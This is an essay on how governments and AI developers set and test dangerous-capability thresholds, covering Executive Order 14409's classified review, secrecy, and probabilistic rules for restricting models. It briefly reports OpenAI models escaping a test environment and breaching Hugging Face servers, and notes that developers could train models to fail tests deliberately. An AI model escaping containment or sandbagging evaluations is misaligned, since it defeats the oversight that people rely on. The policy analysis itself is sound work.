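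The problem extends beyond biology to AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold at the time, but added that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had committed to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

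On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber. It restricted the model's network and tool access, monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

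In all four cases, the company treated "we can't rule it out" as enough reason to add precautions, but not to abandon the model. That seems about right, since the evidence was weak and the company could later relax the precautions.

### How OpenAI ruled Astra in

Astra was in the gap only briefly. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

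Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that didn't establish that it met the threshold. ExploitBench starts from known vulnerabilities, while the threshold concerns unknown ones, and OpenAI worried that the training data had contained the answers. So it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this test, Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

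Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because the model did something close to what the threshold describes. It also shows an advantage of thresholds over rankings, because a threshold requires only proof that the model can do the task.

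Even so, OpenAI had to use judgement. The threshold requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. It also requires that the model work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't describe how much help the experts gave during their tests. OpenAI was probably right to conclude that its model met the threshold, but another company with the same results could have argued that its own model had not.

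OpenAI released Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards and concluded that they sufficiently reduced the risk. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days, while it was rewriting the framework because it thought the existing one no longer fitted its models. That speed may have been justified, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, set the safeguards and approved the result, so its decision can't reassure an outsider as much as the same decision by an independent body would.

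### Turning a sentence into a test

Words such as "meaningful", "many" and "reasonably hardened" give whoever chooses the tests a lot of discretion. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague". It also points out that a model might help human hackers enormously before it automates their work, so it could be very dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

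Officials could disagree about whether Mythos Preview meets that threshold, depending on which of two reasonable tests they used. Its takeover of UK AISI's undefended network doesn't show that it could automate an operation against a reasonably hardened target. But Epoch AI's results on exploit development suggest that it might still qualify under the other half of the definition, which concerns finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

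Developers with full access to their own models have trouble with this too. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. One question was whether a model would cross the threshold if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady because other sources of progress were slowing down. Anthropic decided that it wouldn't, though a reader of the earlier wording could easily have concluded that it would.

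Companies also measure from different starting points. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI considers how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. In its 2025 safety paper, Google DeepMind compares a model with "existing tools", which keep changing.

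A capability threshold can replace a ranking of models only if its baseline is fixed. A competitor's new release then doesn't affect whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the baseline moves, the first model to offer a dangerous ability may exceed the threshold, while the second may not, because it adds little to what people can already do. With a fixed baseline, however, even models that anyone can download will eventually exceed the threshold, and restricting one model will then achieve very little.

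Because the definitions differ, a regulator can't treat the companies' labels as a common scale. OpenAI had treated one of its models as High in cyber as early as February 2026. If the Commerce Department had used the High threshold in June, it would have had to explain why it was restricting only Anthropic. The Critical threshold might have given it a better case, because OpenAI had placed none of its own models that high by then. If tests had shown that only Mythos 5 crossed it, the threshold would have singled out that model without a ranking. There is no public sign that anyone ran such tests before the order.

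These problems are a reason to have one body set the threshold and run the same tests on every model, not a reason to give up on thresholds. That body can also decide beforehand what to do when tests conflict. Under the thresholds from the start of this section, 50% on ExploitBench and 70% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are both over if passing either test is enough, and neither is if a model has to pass both. Officials can argue about which rule is wiser, but both rules treat the two companies alike. To restrict one model and not the other, a regulator would have to drop one of the tests.

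Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal AI standards centre decide when a pause in training is warranted (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### When caution becomes an admission

A company that admits its model is dangerous gives a regulator evidence against it. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the best argument for restricting Fable 5 was that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public. OpenAI has since called Astra Critical and described the attacks it can carry out. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying a model's release and limiting staff use of it. According to Johnson, he said that without matching safeguards the model was more likely to help bad actors or take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

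If officials restricted models based on such statements, they would penalize companies that test thoroughly and publish the results. A competitor with an equally capable model but no cyber threshold would avoid restriction because it would have nothing to report. Developers would soon learn to test less or to word their findings more carefully.

Part of the answer is to read developers' statements accurately. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said that it couldn't rule out an ability. A regulator who cites this as proof that the model had the ability is misquoting Anthropic. OpenAI, by contrast, said that Astra had crossed the threshold and gave evidence. It would be strange for a regulator to ignore that evidence just because it came from the developer.

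But even a company's clear admission supports only the claim that its model is dangerous, and the accompanying safeguards may make the deployed product safer than a rival's. It makes sense to use a company's label to trigger a government test of that model and any other model likely to be near the same threshold. A cautious company would then face extra testing, a much smaller penalty than a ban, and other companies couldn't avoid testing by staying silent.

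### What California and New York require

State laws now require large developers to disclose some safety information. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

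California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, but its definition of catastrophic risk is much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers some cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Partly for such reasons, companies address the law in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks.

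New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and they must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature agreed to drop that ban and bring the law closer to California's.

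Neither law sets up a licensing system or lets a state agency order a specific model off the market. A developer can violate these laws by hiding its thresholds or ignoring its own framework, but not simply by having a model that exceeds a threshold. The federal government applies a classified threshold to individual models under Executive Order 14409.

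## What if the government's tests are secret?

People outside OpenAI can argue about whether Astra met the Critical threshold, because OpenAI published the threshold and some of its evidence. Very few people can argue about whether a model meets the federal threshold for cyber ability, because that threshold and the tests behind it are classified under Executive Order 14409.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

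President Trump signed the order ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the text in the Federal Register, several agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order doesn't define that term further, and its benchmarking doesn't extend to biological or chemical weapons.

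The order adds that the NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Read strictly, the phrase could refer only to where the threshold lies, not to which models cross it. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes it to mean that the Director designates individual models. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), says the Director can both set the threshold and decide which models cross it. That seems right, because the order doesn't assign anyone else to apply the threshold.

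Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it "for a period of up to 30 days". They can also work with officials to choose trusted partners, outside organisations that get the model after this period but before the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer than a month to sell it to everyone.

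The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but the government keeps its powers under other laws. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes that the disclaimer does not address export controls, and calls a covered frontier model "a strong candidate for regulation". A company that volunteers its model for testing may therefore help the government build a case for a compulsory restriction. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model can't sue under the order itself.

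### Approved customers before published rules

The government was approving customers for new models before it had finished the framework. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, although OpenAI was not under an export control order. The non-profit Protect Democracy alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) against four federal agencies that OpenAI had negotiated a private agreement with the government.

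On the same day, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The two companies' customers were in much the same position, but Commerce had acted through a formal letter that Congress or a court could examine. If OpenAI's restriction was based only on a private agreement, an excluded customer would have had much less to challenge.

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House had described a much more limited process, stating that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (PBS News, *Trump signs executive order*). By late August, a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta,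 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. A White House official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios later reported that officials presented the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have to rely largely on memory.

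Sources briefed on the framework told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. One source described the government's approach as "you know what I mean".

"State of the art" is a comparison, so this definition seems to bring back the ranking that a threshold was meant to replace. A model could be as dangerous as last year's covered models and still fall outside the definition because better ones have since come out. The framework also excludes open models, even though a review before release would be most useful for them, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The exclusion may make little difference for Chinese models, whose developers would probably not volunteer them for NSA testing anyway.

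### What the government has refused to release

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The first release was 132 pages, almost all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of 30 more records, which total 60 pages. It did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

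Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the government had to provide of the records it was withholding. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government says is the record that covers its legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are emails and one letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest of these is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials therefore seem to have chosen partners before completing the rules.

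The government says releasing this information could cause "grave damage to national security". One exemption it claims for the framework applies only to properly classified information. This claim seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, unless the government classified the framework later or the official spoke imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

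### The halt to CAISI's reports

The public has also lost a source of test results. Two days before the June export control order, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

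Some of CAISI's work is still public, but it seems to have stopped publishing reports devoted to leading American models. It took part in the July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the results are public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of chemistry risks that the company Scale made with the centre. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, invites public comments on the centre's draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things.

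That is a serious loss for anyone trying to judge the comparison claim, because CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contained one of the best public comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kessler also pointed to CAISI when members of Congress asked who had analysed Anthropic's models for the Commerce Department.

### Good reasons for secrecy

If developers know the test tasks, they can train their models on them. This usually raises scores, but a company that wants to avoid a restriction could instead train its model to fail those tasks while leaving its general hacking ability intact. The model would then score below the threshold and still be almost as useful to an attacker. Publishing the exact threshold would make this easier, since the developer would know how far the score had to drop.

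A realistic hacking test can also be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's strongest evidence about Astra came from attacks on real software. If the NSA tests models on flaws that nobody has fixed, publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. Other tasks might show how the agency breaks into computers. Even the threshold might indicate which attacks the government thinks its networks can't withstand.

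These are strong reasons to keep the current tasks secret, and decent ones for the exact threshold, but they don't explain why companies couldn't photograph a seven-page description of a procedure. According to *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, the White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) found it unclear whether officials were protecting national security or didn't want input from outside experts.

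The critics mostly accept that some things should stay secret. Protect Democracy says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In September more than two dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. The government also has a fair commercial reason not to name trusted partners, since it says the names come from developers' confidential customer lists, but it could still publish the criteria for choosing them.

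### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't catch mistakes in a test they know nothing about. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Small details can distort a result, as a fault in METR's scoring and UK AISI's work on token budgets showed. The NSA may have handled such problems well, but the public has no way to know.

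Even a test with no mistakes in it can give the wrong answer by chance. Suppose the classified test has 40 tasks, like Cybench, and the threshold is 50%. Model A can solve 45% of tasks of this kind and model B can solve 55%. Model A would still score at least 50% about 32% of the time, and model B would score below 50% about 21% of the time. If the two scores vary independently, the government would designate the weaker model and clear the stronger one in

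0.32 × 0.21 ≈ 7%

of cases. With 400 tasks, the chance of this falls to about 1 in 2,000. Anyone who knew the number of tasks and the scores could estimate how far to trust the result, without learning anything about the tasks themselves.

Secrecy also makes a decision harder to contest. Protect Democracy writes that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify." Anthropic could answer Amazon's report in June because it knew what the researchers had asked Fable 5 to do. If the evidence had been a score on a classified test, Anthropic could not have rerun the test on its competitors' models or shown the evidence to outside experts such as Katie Moussouris.

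Companies that have seen the rules also have an advantage over those that haven't. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the largest developers already have the security teams and government contacts they need for a classified review.

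This disadvantage may be small for now, because companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework. But a company whose next model might be covered has to plan for a possible delay without knowing the rules, while three of its largest competitors helped edit them. Semafor reports a related industry worry that companies may not volunteer for a review they know so little about. The government would then learn less about unfamiliar developers than about those it already knows well.

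Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy slows safety research. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed investigations within about six weeks. But researchers working on this kind of failure can't find out whether the federal review tests for it. The example is a good argument for publishing what the tests are meant to detect, though it doesn't show that publishing the test tasks themselves would be safe.

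### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already do classified work and have secure facilities. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a particular model is designated. Under the proposal, government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would publish criteria for trusted partners.

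This would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some extra time. It is less convincing as protection against political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. Even an assessor independent of Anthropic could be reluctant to contradict the Pentagon during its dispute with the company. A requirement to send any disagreement to Congress would help, because Congress would then know if the NSA overruled an assessor.

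### Secret tasks with published methods

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI, argues that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. Developers could train on the tasks if all of them were published, but a tester can keep its tasks private and still explain how the test works. CAISI did so with two of the benchmarks it used to evaluate DeepSeek's V4 Pro. NIST has since launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

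The NSA could publish a good deal without revealing a single current task:

- the number of tasks and the skills they cover
- the token budget, the number of attempts and how testers choose a scaffold
- the margin of error, and the rule for deciding when tests conflict
- old tasks, once software makers have fixed the flaws in them

Developers could still use this information to train for the general style of the test. That is a much smaller problem than training on the answers, and the NSA could reduce it by writing new tasks regularly.

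The exact threshold could stay secret and still be protected from tampering. Before testing any models, the NSA could write down the threshold, add some random text so that nobody can guess it, run the result through a hash function, which turns a document into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint. A judge or inspector with security clearance could later repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match, because even a small change to the document would produce a different one. A match would show that officials hadn't moved the threshold after seeing which company's model was above it, though not that the threshold was sensible.

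### Telling the developer

The executive order already lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A stronger rule would require officials to give a developer its own model's scores, the test settings and the test records before a designation takes effect. The developer could then point out a broken tool or a misread answer. It wouldn't need to see tasks that the NSA still uses. US courts have sometimes required the government to hand over the unclassified part of its evidence in other national security cases.

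The developer would also need its competitors' results to dispute the comparison claim, and those may contain the competitors' confidential information. An outside expert with security clearance could check the results and report only whether the testers had treated the models alike. This would be fairer to the developer, but customers and smaller companies would learn nothing from it.

In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would classify models as national security risks. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, Campus Technology reports. The same format would suit individual designations. The public part could name the model, the ability in question and the strength of the evidence, and the annex could hold the tasks and the exact scores.

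Representative Lori Trahan would go further and move oversight out of the national security agencies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that she co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and wants AI governance in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would have less need to classify its work by default, but it would still depend on the NSA for knowledge of real attacks. It would also need a legal duty to publish, because CAISI's reports did not stay public even though CAISI is part of a civilian department.

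## How strong must the evidence be when tests disagree?

If officials publish a test's methods and margin of error, outsiders can see how uncertain the result is. Officials still have to decide whether the result is good enough to act on, and that depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. Let *H* be the expected harm if the model has the ability and is not restricted, *a* the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and *K* the loss the restriction would cause. *K* includes lost sales, interrupted work, and the software flaws that defenders miss because they can no longer use the model.

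If officials do nothing, the expected harm is *pH*. If they restrict the model, they pay *K* and still face the harm that the restriction doesn't prevent, for a total of *p*(1 − *a*)*H* + *K*. Restricting is the better choice when

*p* × *a* × *H* > *K*, or equivalently *p* > *K*/(*aH*).

Suppose the harm would be ten times the cost of restricting, and a restriction would prevent all of it. Officials should then restrict the model if *p* exceeds 0.1, even if it is probably harmless. But if similar models stay on sale and most attackers switch to them, *a* might fall to 0.2. *p* must then exceed 0.5, which is the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". If *a* falls below 0.1, *p* would have to exceed 1, so no evidence about the model could justify restricting it, because the restriction would cost more than the harm it prevented even if the danger were certain.

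Nobody can measure *H* well, and an official who estimates it ten times too high will set the required probability ten times too low. The rule is still useful because people who disagree about an order can find out which of the four numbers they dispute. In its June letter, the Commerce Department named a kind of harm but gave no facts about *p* or *a*.

### Two tests that disagree

Suppose officials start with a probability of 0.2 that a model has the dangerous ability, and then run two tests. The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more often a dangerous model would produce it than a harmless one. The model does well on the first test, a result with a likelihood ratio of 4. It does badly on the second, a result with a ratio of 0.5. If the tests are independent, officials can multiply the ratios. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the new odds are

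0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5,

which is a probability of 1/3. That is enough when the restriction would prevent all the harm and too little when it would prevent a fifth. The evidence about the model is the same in both cases, and so is the disagreement between the tests.

Conflicting rankings of rival models often matter more for *a* than for *p*. If one benchmark puts a competitor level with the restricted model and another puts it far behind, officials may still be quite sure that the restricted model is dangerous. They are unsure whether attackers could simply switch. Suppose they think it equally likely that *a* is 0.2 and that it is 1. The average is 0.6, so *p* must exceed about 0.17, and 1/3 is enough. (This treats the two uncertainties as unrelated, which is doubtful if the same benchmark supplied the evidence for both.)

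### When the tests aren't independent

Two tests that share tasks, a grader or a scaffold tend to produce the same errors. Suppose a model does well on both, and each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the tests are independent, the probability that the model has the capability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but if the second repeats the first, the probability rises only to 0.5. If a restriction requires a probability above 0.5, officials who mistake the second test for independent evidence will restrict a model they should have left alone.

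The effect on conflicting results is harder to predict. Suppose dangerous models pass the first test 80% of the time and the second 60%, while harmless models pass each test 20% of the time. These rates give the likelihood ratios in the earlier example, but officials need to know how often each kind of model passes the first test and fails the second.

| How the tests are related | Dangerous models with this pattern | Harmless models with this pattern | Probability that the model is dangerous |
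|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32% | 16% | 0.33 |
| Correlated for both kinds of model | 24% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Correlated only for dangerous models | 20% | 16% | 0.24 |

Correlation raises the estimate in one case and lowers it in the other, so a regulator can't correct for it by discounting everything a little. Testers have to run both tests on many models whose abilities they already know from other evidence, and count how often the results disagree. There may be only a handful of such cases among the most capable models, so officials should try a range of assumptions and see whether the decision changes.

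### Does the decision survive other choices?

A decision is robust if it stays the same under every reasonable choice of tests and weights. Officials can reach a robust decision even when the tests disagree. The table shows the decision based on the two independent tests discussed earlier, first together and then each alone.

| Evidence used | Probability | Restrict if *a* = 1? (over 0.1) | Restrict if *a* = 0.5? (over 0.2) | Restrict if *a* = 0.2? (over 0.5) |
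|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second test only | 0.11 | Yes | No | No |
| Both tests | 0.33 | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice of test changes the decision when *a* is 0.5, but not when it is 1 or 0.2. At 0.5, an official who cites only one test is hiding the question of which test is better. The starting probability also needs to be varied. If it had been 0.1 instead of 0.2, the second test alone would have given 0.05, and the order would no longer be robust even with *a* at 1.

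When officials rely on an index, the weight it gives each test matters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduced a safety index on December 1 that combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. The index rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. That balance suits a company choosing a model for its customers, but a regulator worried about deliberate attackers would reasonably give the adversarial test more weight.

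The gap between two models changes in a straight line as weight moves from one test to another, so the worst case is always at the edge of the permitted range and is easy to check. Suppose model A beats model B by 8, 6, 5 and 3 points on four tests and loses by 10 on the fifth. With equal weights, A leads by 2.4 points. If each test may count for anything between 10% and 30%, A still leads by at least 0.3 points. If the maximum rises to 40%, B can lead by up to 1.2 points. A leads under every weighting only if B beats it on none of the five tests.

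Whether a ranking holds up depends on which choices of tests and weights count as reasonable. Someone free to choose any test and any weight can overturn almost any ranking, and a developer facing an order has a strong incentive to do so. Officials should therefore set the range of permitted choices before they see the scores. They should drop a test only for reasons that would apply whatever its result, such as leaked answers or scores near the maximum. A conclusion that doesn't hold across that range may still be right, but officials shouldn't present it as what the tests show.

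### Short orders and lasting ones

A one-month order doesn't need less evidence than a one-year order merely because it is shorter. A shorter order imposes a smaller burden but also prevents less harm. If both shrink by the same factor, the required probability, *K*/(*aH*), stays the same.

A short order can rest on weaker evidence when the harm would come early. In the case where *a* is 0.2 and the year's harm is ten times the year's cost, suppose half of that harm would come in the first month, while defenders are still fixing their systems, and the cost is spread evenly over the year. A one-month order costs *K*/12 and, if the model is dangerous, prevents harm of 0.2 × 5*K*, or *K*. Officials therefore need a probability of danger of only about 0.08 to justify it. To extend the order for the other eleven months, they would need about 0.92, because the extension would cost nearly as much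 as the harm it could prevent. With *p* at 1/3, they should impose the short order and let it lapse unless much stronger evidence turns up.

An official gave a similar reason in June, saying the model had to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks until the government had hardened its own systems. That was a good argument for a temporary order, but the letter set no end date.

Costs can also come early, as they did when the June order interrupted customers' work. If half of *K* and half of the harm fall in the first month, the required probability returns to 0.5 and the short order has no advantage. Officials can reduce the early cost by blocking new customers first or by giving existing customers a few days to move their work, though attackers who already have access would also get those days.

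A review also limits the damage from a mistaken order, provided the review takes place. Once an order is in force, the developer bears most of the burden and the agency has little reason to hurry. An expiry date gives the agency a reason to act, because it has to produce evidence to renew the order. The order should also name the tests that will decide the renewal, or officials could keep finding new reasons to extend it.

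### When another test is worth the wait

More testing is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose the probability *p* that a model is dangerous is 1/3, and officials can run a third independent test, which dangerous models pass 80% of the time and harmless ones 20%. A pass would raise *p* to 0.67 and a failure would lower it to 0.11. Both are above the 0.1 required if the restriction would prevent all the harm. Officials would then restrict the model whatever the result, so they shouldn't wait for the test.

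If the restriction would prevent a fifth of the harm, a pass raises the probability above 0.5, to 0.67, and changes the decision. The restriction would then prevent an expected 0.67 × 2*K* of harm and cost *K*, a gain of about 0.33*K*. The model has a 40% chance of passing, so the test is worth about 0.4 × 0.33*K*, or 0.13*K*, if the result comes quickly.

Money is rarely an obstacle to testing, since even UK AISI's 50-million-token hacking runs cost about $10 each on average. Delay matters more. If the test takes a month and half of the harm falls in that month, even a pass comes too late, because the resulting probability of 0.67 is well short of the 0.92 officials would need to restrict the model for the remaining eleven months. They would do better to impose the one-month order and test the model while the order is in force.

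The choice of tests matters as much as the number of tests. Rerunning a benchmark the model has already passed mostly produces evidence correlated with the earlier result. Trying the same jailbreak on rival models may do more to settle the decision, because it gives direct evidence about *a*.

### The dispute over precaution

Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about which of these numbers deserves most attention. Supporters of precaution stress *H*. The classic version of precaution in environmental policy comes from the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma", but do not settle it in favour of either side.

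The best argument for precaution is that some mistakes can't be undone. A government can lift an unnecessary order after two weeks, but it can't retrieve a stolen model or reverse an attack on a hospital. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, similarly argues that the country can't wait for people to be harmed. It would give government agencies six months to set and publish hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, much as the Energy Department categorizes nuclear hazards.

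Cass Sunstein gave the standard reply in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Restrictions also create risks, so a principle that forbids taking risks would forbid the restriction too. For example, taking Fable 5 away from defenders leaves some flaws in place for attackers to find. The argument has another problem when an order covers only one model. Anyone who puts *H* at 10,000 times *K* can justify a restriction on a probability of 0.01%, if the restriction would prevent all the harm. Almost every advanced model would meet that standard, so the argument gives no reason to single one out. Precaution is a better argument for the hazard scale, which would apply to everyone.

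Supporters of evidence-based policy worry more about *p* and *a*. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Their position is most convincing where officials don't understand how a harm would come about, because a restriction that targets the wrong cause has all its usual drawbacks and prevents almost none of the harm.

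Developers' capability thresholds similarly set out beforehand what the evidence must show, which makes it harder to ask for more once the result is inconvenient. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for advanced cyber risks can be difficult to set and evaluate.

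*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for strong evidence can become a way to avoid acting. It cites the tobacco industry, which called for more research while resisting regulation. AI developers control access to their models and to much of the data about misuse, so evidence of harm may be missing because nobody made them produce it. If so, its absence does little to show that a model is safe.

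A developer's refusal to let the government test a model can be evidence that the model is dangerous. Suppose developers of harmless models would refuse 10% of the time and developers of dangerous ones 40%. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the first test in the example. These rates are invented, and a company may refuse because it distrusts the agency or wants to protect trade secrets, so officials should be wary of inferring much from a single refusal.

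The objection is sound, but it doesn't support an order against one model. If officials lack evidence about every model, they have a reason to test every model. A duty to submit to tests is also far less burdensome than a ban, so the rule allows it on much weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues themselves want the first regulations to help people identify and study the risks.

Two large companies now support much of this. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether the law should put the most dangerous abilities off-limits. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to establish safeguards that already have broad support and strengthen them as they learn. Both companies can afford to comply more easily than a small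 competitor could, which matters when they help write the rules. The proposals are still sensible, because test results would help officials whichever side of the argument they started on.

### Marginal risk

People who focus on marginal risk ask about *a*. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues ask how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or older technologies such as web search. They found that research on many kinds of misuse was too thin to answer this. The best argument for their approach is that an order against one model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

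Attackers may have had other models to choose from in the summer of 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A restriction on Fable 5 alone would therefore have prevented very little for dangerous tasks that all four models can do, though other models' weak safeguards are irrelevant for tasks that only Fable 5's underlying model can do. FAR.AI published the results on July 29, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they don't show how well Fable 5 would have resisted jailbreaks on June 12.

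Some safety rules already include a comparison of this kind. METR (2025) published an example safety framework for AI developers, drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One of the framework's security duties depends on how the model compares with open-weight models already on the market. This makes sense for theft, since few people would steal a model if they could download a better one.

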